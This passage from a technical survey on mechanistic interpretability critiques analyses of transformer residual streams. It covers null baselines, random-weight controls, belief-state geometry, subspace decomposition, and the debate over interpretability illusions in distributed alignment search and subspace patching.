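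In noisy data, this arc would be hard to tell from the one without stages. The difference is clearer in the later components, which account for none of the variance in the staged path and 17% in the 33-state path without stages. It is clearest in the cosines between updates, which are 1 within a stage and 0 between stages, but 0 for every pair in the path without stages. An analyst who suspects stages should check these cosines before running PCA on the states.

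### Published paths through the layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat depth as time and study the residual stream with methods from neuroscience. They recorded the last token's state before every attention and feed-forward sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 states for each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and ran PCA on all the states together. The average path was curved, which perpendicular updates would produce if part of each update were the same for all texts.

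Fernando and Guitchounts also correlated the value of each coordinate at one sublayer with its value at the next, across texts. Most correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They find this continuity surprising because the architecture gives single coordinates no special meaning. But the residual stream is a running sum, so values carry over from layer to layer along any direction. If the embedding and each update add independent variation of equal size, the correlation between the sum of n contributions and the sum of n + 1 is √(n/(n + 1)). This is 0.82 for n = 2, 0.95 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 60.

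A count of rotations seems harder to dismiss as a product of principal component analysis. The count comes from plotting each coordinate's rate of change across layers against its value and adding up the turns in the resulting path. The average was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled.

A plot of this kind tends to rotate whatever the data. The path moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative, so it tends to circle clockwise. For a coordinate that follows a random walk with independent, normally distributed updates, the average turn is 90°/√2, or about 64°, if the rate of change at a layer is calculated as half the difference between the values on either side. A path through 64 points has 62 turns, which add up to about 11 rotations, almost exactly the reported figure.

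The shuffled control could not have revealed this. The result near zero suggests that each point keeps its rate of change when shuffled. If so, a random order is as likely as its reverse, and reversing the order also reverses the direction of rotation, so the average over many shuffles has to be zero. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) used a better shuffle on recordings of neurons, exchanging the experimental conditions at random, separately for each neuron. This kept each response smooth over time but removed the coordination between neurons, and the principal components still rotated.

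The null doesn't explain some of the findings. Updates in Llama grow longer, most steeply in the last third of the model, whereas the null's updates stay the same length. Fernando and Guitchounts also report that the mutual information between neighbouring layers (a measure of statistical dependence of any form) falls sharply in the early layers while the correlation r rises. For normally distributed values, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²), so it should rise too. The fall may be real, or it may come from how they estimated mutual information. Their printed formula adds up probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. If the evaluation points spread out with the data, such a sum shrinks as activations grow.

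Their perturbation test is the most interesting exception. They replaced a state with a point on a grid in the plane of PC1 and PC2, set all other components to their averages, and followed the path through the next 12 sublayers. In the null, updates don't depend on the state, so a displaced path would stay parallel to the original. A path that returned to the original would be evidence that updates do depend on the state.

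So far, the evidence for a return is weak. Fernando and Guitchounts tested a single prompt, and the two versions of their paper report recovery at different layers. In the longer version, they describe robust recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23 and highly variable paths from layer 0. In the shorter conference version, they describe a pull towards the original states at layers 0 and 7, and none at later layers. Even a clear return would not necessarily mean that the model corrects errors. If the other tokens kept their states, attention could have copied the same information from them again. Running the test on an untrained network would show whether the return depends on training.

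*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports a clear progression across layers in GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B. Its plots use states scaled to unit length without subtracting the mean, so the null model needs a separate calculation. Suppose each layer adds a contribution of equal length, perpendicular to all the others. The cosine between the state after n contributions and a later state after m contributions is then √(n/m). With many layers, the first two uncentred components of the scaled states hold 69% and 13% of the total squared length. (The exact shares are 4/z², where z runs through the zeros of the Bessel function J₀.) The first component has the same sign at every layer, and the second changes sign at 48% of the depth. The layers therefore line up in order along a curve even though they differ only in the direction of their contributions.

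The study's main finding is that the outputs of attention and feed-forward parts occupy separate regions of the plot in the middle layers. They remain separate when the outputs are scaled to unit length and when PCA is replaced with UMAP, a nonlinear alternative. The null has only one kind of update, so it can't produce this separation. A simple explanation would be that each kind of part has its own average output, shared by many layers. Whatever the explanation, the separation is between two parts of the same layer, so it doesn't show whether the layers form stages.

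### Untrained networks as a baseline

Perpendicular updates are a suitable null for claims about the shape of a path. Many other claims are about what a component represents, for example that it tracks the sentiment of a text. One can test these by running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

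The paper recreates this mistake using BERT with random weights. The researchers averaged the model's states over each of 300 film reviews, ran PCA at every layer, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. About one in 20 such tests will pass by chance, so a correction for multiple tests removes this kind of error.

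Other results are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect sentiment at each layer of the trained BERT and did the same for 100 copies with random weights. To compare them, they used

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

Every layer of the trained model did far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders recover features that look interpretable from transformers with random weights.

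With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is just under 0.01, which is low enough for one test chosen in advance. An analyst who tests 12 layers and corrects for multiple tests by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs at least 239 copies for any layer to pass.

### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a failure to compare with random networks as part of a larger problem, that the data often fit more than one explanation. Suppose that two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. Keeping only A reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does keeping only B. The two circuits are equally small, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. Setting A and B by hand shows that the output responds to both.

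The paper's remedy is for researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure the errors of those explanations. They should then report every explanation that fits about as well as the best one, along with its uncertainty and a comparison with suitable nulls.

For stages, the questions could be how removing each layer's update affects the later layers and the output. The candidate explanations could be all 36,457 ways to divide 32 layers into at most five consecutive stages, including the division with a single stage. If many different divisions predict the effects almost equally well, the boundaries in any one of them mean little.

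The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. Plots of paths through the layers are useful for that purpose, but citing one as evidence for stages is a problem.

### What random networks preserve

One can object that an untrained network differs from the dead salmon because it still receives the text, whereas the fish had no information about the photographs. Random embeddings give each word its own vector, and averaging these over a review leaves a rough record of which words the review contains. The random layers scramble this record without erasing it, so a classifier can still learn from labelled examples that "awful" suggests a negative review and "wonderful" a positive one. This surviving word information may also explain the features that sparse autoencoders find, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to interpret whether or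 not the network has learned anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this point. In discussing its part-of-speech results, it says that most layers may well contain the information, much of which is already available in the token embeddings. On this view, the relevant measure is how much the trained model adds to the random one.

An experiment with Pythia-160M separated the contribution of the embeddings from that of the layers after them. Researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's states as it processed their names, both in the trained model and in a version that kept the trained embeddings but had randomised layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, but rose slightly after the trained ones. Most of the apparent map of the world was therefore already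 in the embeddings.

The difference in score between trained and random layers does not measure how much the trained layers compute. A trained model could discard the information in the embeddings and later recompute it from context. Its score might then barely exceed the random-layer baseline, even though its layers had computed all of that information.

The right null model therefore depends on the claim being tested. It should remove the structure the claim is about and keep as much of the data's other structure as possible.

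| Claim | Null baseline | What the baseline keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The path through the layers has stages | Updates in random directions | The number of layers and the length of each update |
| The order of the updates matters to the path | The same updates in random order | Every update and the final state |
| Training produced the structure | The same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the input text |
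| The layers produced it, not the embeddings | Trained embeddings followed by random layers | The text and everything the embeddings encode |
| A component has a special relation to the unembedding | Randomly rotated states with the unembedding fixed | All variances, and all angles between states |
| A component tracks a property of the text | Shuffled labels | The states and their components |

Using the wrong row can make a test worthless. For example, rotating all the states together leaves the path's shape unchanged, so it can't test a claim about stages. An untrained network is also a poor null for the bend at mid-depth. Its layers have independent random weights, so their updates should be nearly perpendicular and produce the bend without training. If a trained model's path is less curved than an untrained network's, the difference may be unrelated to stages.

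A difference between a trained network and a random one shows only that training changed the measured quantity. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 dominates in the trained Pythia-160M. This dominance would pass any test against random weights, but it comes from massive activations and is not evidence of a stage in the prediction.

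## Tests on models whose correct subspaces are known in advance

A null model shows what an analysis finds when there is no structure to detect. Researchers can also test the analysis on small models for which they know the correct result. If they write the program that generates the training text, they can calculate what a perfect predictor has to remember. From this they can predict the number of dimensions and the arrangement of the points before looking at the activations.

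### A belief inside a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few latent states (usually called hidden states, but unrelated to a transformer's hidden states). At each step it moves to a state according to fixed probabilities and emits a token, and the transformer receives only the tokens.

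The best possible predictor keeps a belief η, which lists the probability of each latent state given the text so far. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving to state j when the process is in state i. After token x, the belief becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

One of their processes, called Mess3, has three latent states and the tokens A, B and C. Suppose that it stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each other token with probability 0.2. A predictor with no information starts from equal beliefs, and the tokens change them as follows:

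| Text so far | Belief in state A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The three numbers always add up to 1, so only two can vary freely. Every belief is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible texts form a fractal inside the triangle.

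Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief b for every input and recorded the final hidden state h, a vector of 64 numbers. They then fitted an affine map, b ≈ Mh + c, by least squares. The map defines a two-dimensional subspace of the hidden-state space, and the states projected onto it closely reproduced the fractal.

A map with 64 input dimensions might produce such a picture by overfitting, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every state to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

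These controls show that the information is present, but not that the model holds more than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, the probability of each token is a linear function of the belief η in its matching state, which is 0.26 + 0.22η with the numbers above. Any model that predicts the next token well must therefore encode this belief in some form in its final hidden state.

The fractal is also only weak evidence that the model updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. A weighted sum of recent tokens, with each token represented by a corner of the triangle and weights that roughly halve at each step back, would form a self-similar pattern too. With the settings above, the best such sum explains about 99% of the variance in the correct beliefs over all three-token texts. To distinguish the two, one would need to compare the model's error with the error of this sum. Shai and colleagues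 say they did not directly test for Bayesian updating.

### Information that the next token doesn't need

In the second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. After the first bit, a predictor that knows its place in the cycle gives the second bit even odds of being 0 or 1, whatever the first was. The first bit still matters because it helps determine the third. A perfect predictor has 36 possible beliefs about which of five latent states the process is in, and these beliefs vary in four dimensions.

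The fitted map recovered these beliefs only from the states of all layers joined into one vector, not from the final state or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the correct ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

That match could come partly from the fitting. An affine map can send 36 points in general position to any 36 targets if the points lie in a space of at least 35 dimensions. So if the joined states form one cluster for each belief, the map could put the clusters into the predicted shape however they were originally arranged. If Shai and colleagues measured the distances after applying the map, as their description suggests, the distances would match too. One could test this by randomly reassigning the 36 beliefs among the clusters and refitting the map. The objection is weaker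 for Mess3 because it has many more distinct beliefs than the state has dimensions.

The failure of the single layers is harder to dismiss, and it matters for claims about stages. Attention gives later positions access to the earlier layers at the current position, so the final state doesn't have to keep information that is useful only for later tokens. An analyst who examined one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that the model lacks this information. A good model also doesn't have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without doing so.

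### Four dimensions or eight

Theory can also predict how several pieces of information share the residual stream. Suppose two three-state processes run side by side and each token encodes the output of both, giving 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of latent states. A joint belief assigns a probability to each combination, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it varies in 8 dimensions, while two separate beliefs, one for each process, vary in only 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions.

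If the two processes are independent given the text, the separate beliefs lose no information, because multiplying them gives the probability of every combination. Otherwise they can lose information. For example, if each of two switches has a 50% chance of being on, the separate beliefs are the same whether the switches always match or are unrelated, while the joint belief differs.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They combined five processes: three copies of Mess3 with the settings above, and two processes that each need a two-dimensional belief and emit one of four outputs. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of outputs became a single token, so nothing in the text marked the five processes. The joint belief varies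 in 242 dimensions, while the separate beliefs together vary in 10.

In an untrained network, explaining 95% of the variance in the last layer's states took about 100 principal components. After training, 11 were enough. By this measure, separate beliefs would need 10 components and a joint belief would need 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results. A joint belief could still be represented in the remaining 5% of the variance.

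Shai and colleagues used two procedures to find the subspace of each factor:

- In the first, they varied one factor's outputs while keeping the outputs of the other four fixed. They subtracted the average state for each fixed setting, pooled the results and ran PCA. The leading components span the factor's subspace.
- In the second, they fitted one linear map from the states to all five beliefs at once. The coefficients for a factor's belief span its subspace. This also works when the factors depend on each other, so that one can't vary alone.

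Overlap here means the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. During training, the overlap between the factors' leading two-dimensional subspaces fell sharply for all ten pairs. Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of only 2/120, or 0.017, so a low value alone would be unremarkable. The comparison with untrained networks is more informative, because the factors' subspaces overlap heavily before training. They do so because each token starts with its own random embedding, so changing any one factor's output replaces the whole embedding.

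As a second check, they added up the numbers of components needed to explain 95% of each factor's variance. After training, the sum was 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data. They take near-equality of these two numbers as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but it shows only that the subspaces share few directions. For example, two lines 10 degrees apart are not perpendicular, but their dimensions still add up to the dimension of the plane they span.

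### When the factors don't separate cleanly

The beliefs can stay separate even if the factors influence each other. In one experiment, the five factors formed a chain in which the outputs of earlier factors changed the behaviour of later ones. The trained network again needed about 10 components. Theory predicts this because the token reveals all the outputs, so the separate beliefs can take them into account.

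Noise breaks this separation. Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. This makes it uncertain whether a given token is genuine, which links the factors because each token is informative about either all five or none of them. The network still compressed its states to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. With ε up to 0.05, it stayed near 10, but at higher levels it later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

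They interpret the early compression as a built-in preference for factoring. The softmax could explain at least part of it more simply. If the factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five outputs, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each factor. Correct logits then vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and the measurements come from the last layer, which mainly supplies the logits. With noise, these sums are only a good first approximation, but the model could learn them before it learns the corrections. Measuring the middle layers in the same way would help separate the two explanations.

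Some of the factoring occurs far from the output. The trained embedding matrix has only about 12 singular values of appreciable size, and its leading directions sort the tokens by their separate outputs. Recurrent networks gave less clear results. One with 32 dimensions needed 10 components to explain 95% of the variance, but one with 64 needed about 16, which is still far fewer than a joint belief would need.

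### Dividing a space without knowing the factors

Both procedures for finding subspaces rely on knowing the factors. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) tried to find such subspaces from activations alone. They then checked them in GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had traced how the model performs two tasks.

The method assumes that the model stores groups of mutually exclusive values. For instance, the previous token can be "the" or "a", but not both. Suppose a state encodes one of ten tokens and one of ten topics. A subspace containing only the token has ten clusters of points, while one that mixes token and topic has up to a hundred. With the same number of samples, each point is usually farther from its nearest neighbour in the mixed subspace.

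The method rotates the space and divides the new coordinates into blocks, which start with 32 dimensions each in GPT-2. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within a block. Periodically, the method estimates the mutual information between blocks and merges pairs that depend strongly on each other. It stops when no pair's mutual information exceeds a threshold.

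Huang and Hahn first tested their method on toy networks that compress known features into fewer dimensions. In one network, 40 features in two exclusive groups shared 12 dimensions, and the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly. In larger examples, the rotation sometimes got stuck and left a few subspaces mixed. The toy networks themselves didn't always separate the groups, and when one had only 10 dimensions for four groups, two of the groups shared a subspace.

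The tests on GPT-2 used the name task that Merullo and colleagues studied and a second task about years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should give higher probability to numbers above 32. The researchers patched one subspace at a time with its values from an altered sentence and measured the change in the prediction. If the subspaces are correct, nearly all the effect of changing one piece of information should come from a single subspace.

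They scored this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and 1 − 1/S if only one of S subspaces has any effect, which is 0.91 for 11 subspaces. A single huge subspace could produce a high score just by containing everything, so they also divided each effect by the subspace's dimension and, separately, by its variance. Layer numbers start at zero.

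| Information changed | Layer | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The average is 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random rotations, at most 0.38 for principal components and 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features. In the test with the starting year, one subspace with 64 of the 768 dimensions lowered the probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points, and the next most effective one lowered it by 5.

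The score of 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests, so it is probably somewhat too high. The median score was 0.63 and the worst was 0.52, still higher than the score for the principal components. With the best setting, the score fell to 0.61 when they collected the activations from a dataset similar to GPT-2's training data, so the subspaces depend partly on the sample of text.

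Huang and Hahn interpreted each subspace by looking for other texts whose states point in a similar direction within it. After layer 4, they could identify separate subspaces for the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. One subspace mixed two kinds of information. If the current token was fairly uncommon and had occurred before, this subspace grouped its state with those of other repeated tokens. Otherwise, it grouped states by the token itself. The model might use the same directions for both, but Huang and Hahn suspect that the method failed to separate them.

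They found no clear meaning for two of the 11 subspaces in that layer. In one, nearly all states point the same way. Their lengths are mostly between 10 and 50 but reach about 2,000 at the end-of-text marker, which looks like a massive activation. A similar subspace after layer 8 had the largest effect in the test on the repeated name's position, so a subspace with no obvious meaning may still matter in the model's computation.

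### From small models to large ones

Natural text has no known generating process from which to calculate the correct beliefs. One can describe any text source as a hidden Markov model with enough latent states, possibly infinitely many, but that description alone doesn't predict any particular shape. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect that beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would then have to compress them, and their theory doesn't yet predict what the model would keep.

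Researchers have begun to look for similar geometry in large models, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) claims in its title that they have it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches pretrained models for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The paper, which describes its findings as preliminary, warns that several features can divide a region so that it looks like such a shape even when the best single feature already carries all the predictive information.

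*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an attempt to make the text more realistic while keeping a known answer. The researchers choose the transition rules for a latent variable with eight states and generate natural-looking text influenced by it. They can then compare the model's states with the correct belief about that variable, but not about the rest of the text.

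Huang and Hahn also applied their method to two models of about 2 billion parameters, using prompts that contradict a known fact, for example by stating that Max Planck's prize was for literature. Some subspaces affected only the model's use of its stored knowledge, and others affected only its use of the prompt. However, they could not check whether these were the right subspaces, because there was no known circuit to compare them with.

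The methods are easier to carry over from small models than the results, because tests on small models can show where the methods fail. For example, one could train tuned lenses on a transformer that has learned a known process and check whether the lenses' readout subspaces contain the belief directions.

A fitted linear map, like a tuned lens, can recover information from a model of any size, but showing that the model uses that information takes an intervention. This test is unusually precise when the process that generated the training data is known, because theory also predicts how the probabilities of all later tokens should change when one belief replaces another.

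## Changing a subspace and watching the prediction

The simplest way to intervene on a subspace is to remove it. With P for the projector onto the subspace and μ for the average hidden state, an ablation replaces the state h by

(I − P)h or h − P(h − μ)

Zero ablation sets Ph, the part of the hidden state h inside the subspace, to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average. When that average is far from zero, zero ablation can produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally has. Isolation keeps Ph and removes the rest of h.

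As with PC1, a harmful ablation shows that the model needs the subspace, but not what information the subspace contains.

Subspace patching tests a more specific claim. One runs the model on inputs A and B, then runs it on B again with part of the state taken from A:

h_patched = h_B + P(h_A − h_B)

In the name task, for example, if two sentences list the names in opposite orders, swapping the model's encoding of the repeated name's position between them should change its answer from "Mary" to "John".

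Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a subspace by training. The analyst writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as "find the position of the repeated name, then return the other name". The program determines what the answer would be if one variable took its value from another input. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions, patches along them, and adjusts them by gradient descent to make that answer more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new input pairs for which the patched model gives the program's answer.

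This training rewards any subspace whose exchange has the right effect, even one that plays no part in the model's normal processing.

### A direction that works although the model doesn't use it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen. For example, a component might have two coordinates, with the output depending only on the second. Its activation is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second could change the output but is zero for both inputs.

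Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, through a coordinate that neither input used. No other patch in the table has any effect.

| Part of B replaced with A's | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
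| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. Along a direction (cos θ, sin θ), the two activations differ by 2 cos θ, so the patch changes the output by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will return an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

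One can also describe the same component without a dormant coordinate. The directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both distinguish A from B and affect the output, but their effects cancel. Patching along only one breaks the cancellation. Much of the later dispute is about which description to prefer.

### The name task and stored facts

Feed-forward layers are likely to contain such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons, whose activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on the layer's output, but activations can still vary along those dimensions with the layer's input.

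Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to the feed-forward part of layer 8. This layer lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, and earlier research had found no significant role for its feed-forward part in the name task. For comparison, they applied DAS to the residual stream after that layer.

The measure is the gap between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one, which averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name. If the gap falls by more than 100%, the repeated name has become more likely than the correct one.

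| What the patch replaces | Reduction of the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in these activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

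The feed-forward results follow the pattern of the worked case. Patching one direction has a clear effect, but patching the whole activation doesn't shift the prediction the intended way, and removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect. For a logit gap of 3.5, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds from 33:1 to about 6.5:1. That rarely changes the answer, but a few components with the same effect could together change it.

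The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so DAS had not just memorised examples. Subspaces of 100 dimensions gave only slightly stronger effects than single directions. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding an effective direction in this layer is therefore not evidence that the layer has learned anything about names.

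They found a more extreme version in factual recall. In GPT2-XL, they trained one direction for each pair of facts, so that patching from "The Colosseum is in", for example, would make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Patching along these directions changed the answers, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. Patching the complete feed-forward activation hardly affected the logit difference between the two answers.

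The result also bears on ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer's output weights W. Earlier research had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Removing part of an activation x along a vector v (not necessarily of length one) has the same effect as a rank-one edit:

W(x − (v · x)v) = (W − Wvvᵀ)x

Makelov and colleagues chose v to imitate ROME's edits, and this worked well in many middle layers. They scored each edit so that 1 would mean the model was completely certain of the new fact. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can evidently work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

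### What the successful direction had to pass

Makelov and colleagues accept the DAS direction in the residual stream because it passed several checks that don't depend on the final answer. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so they considered only the subspace that the three main mover heads read through their query matrices, which has 192 of the 768 dimensions. The DAS direction's projection onto this subspace has 91% of its full length, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

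They also calculated the direction that most changes how these heads divide their attention between the two names. Its cosine with the DAS direction is 0.78, while random directions typically have cosines of about 0.04. Activations along both directions clearly separate the two name orders, and the inhibition heads write to the DAS direction, as the known circuit requires.

The residual stream is also a safer place to patch, because all earlier components at that position must pass their information through it, whereas a signal can bypass a feed-forward layer. Even so, patching along the DAS direction reduces the gap more than replacing the whole state does, so it may push the signal somewhat beyond its natural value.

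These checks needed a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. For a new task, an analyst could still patch the whole component and test the direction with its disconnected part removed, but would not know which later heads should read the direction.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the supposed illusions are discoveries about how networks distribute information. Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects explanations that everyone accepts.

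They take an example from the original paper, a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit appears to carry the signal. Patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

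Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the third unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of only 1.8. The accepted direction has lost 80% of its effect, so by this test it is an illusion too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, but a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the claim in the reply's footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger is mistaken. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the accepted direction from the supposedly illusory one. The output is a single number, so every direction with any effect on it has the same remainder after rescaling, and both directions pass. Without rescaling,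 the supposedly illusory direction does even better than the accepted one, with an output of 2.6.

The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs and different directions generally have different remainders, so the test can be informative.

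More generally, activations vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, and there is no reason they shouldn't. A direction that follows this natural variation will usually have a disconnected part, so a disconnected part is not enough reason to reject the direction.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments:

- They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. In earlier work with the model Alpaca, they had reached about 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input.
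- A percentage reduction of the gap can mislead. If the probabilities of the two names are 50.5% and 49.5%, lowering the first to 50.25% halves the gap without changing the answer.
- The fact directions each came from a single pair of facts and were tested on that same pair. The hypothesis amounted to "return the other input's answer", which fits any model that gives an answer.

The second point matters less for GPT-2's average gap of 3.5, because a reduction of nearly half is a substantial change. The third point seriously weakens the fact experiment, but not the name task, which used new test sentences.

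In their own experiments on the name task, Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results, with 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward activations. They also used DAS to trace where the position signal arises. Accuracy was 11% before layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention part and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer was enough, which suggests the signal is spread over several heads.

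Makelov et al. and Wu et al. agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what a successful patch shows. Makelov et al. want to know whether the model normally uses the pathway, and find it implausible that most feed-forward layers contain pairs of real signals that cancel exactly. Wu et al. count such pairs as real causal structure and rely on high accuracy over many new examples to rule out accidental successes.

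The first criterion is the relevant one for claims about how a prediction forms, because a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text can't be a stage in processing it. The random-weight experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that these directions reveal something the network has learned. However, the rule about accuracy would have excluded the feed-forward direction in the name task. A more decisive example would be a direction that reaches high accuracy on many new inputs and still depends on a dormant pathway.

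### States that no input produces

A patch combines parts of two states, and the combination may never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 · r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, some patched state will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates.

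They found such departures in practice with three methods: adding average differences between states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and using a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size. In each case, the changed states were farther from a sample of natural states than such samples were from one another.

An unnatural hidden state h + δ may be harmless. If the next matrix W maps the change δ to zero, then W(h + δ) = Wh, and later layers receive exactly what they would have received without δ. Other changes activate pathways that are normally inactive. These changes may produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, or alter behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

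Whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on the claim. In the copying network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x), so (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are both unnatural. Both give the right output for input 5 and are harmless to a claim about that output alone. But (3, 2, 1) activates the second unit, which is zero for every real input, so it can't support a claim about how the network normally copies.

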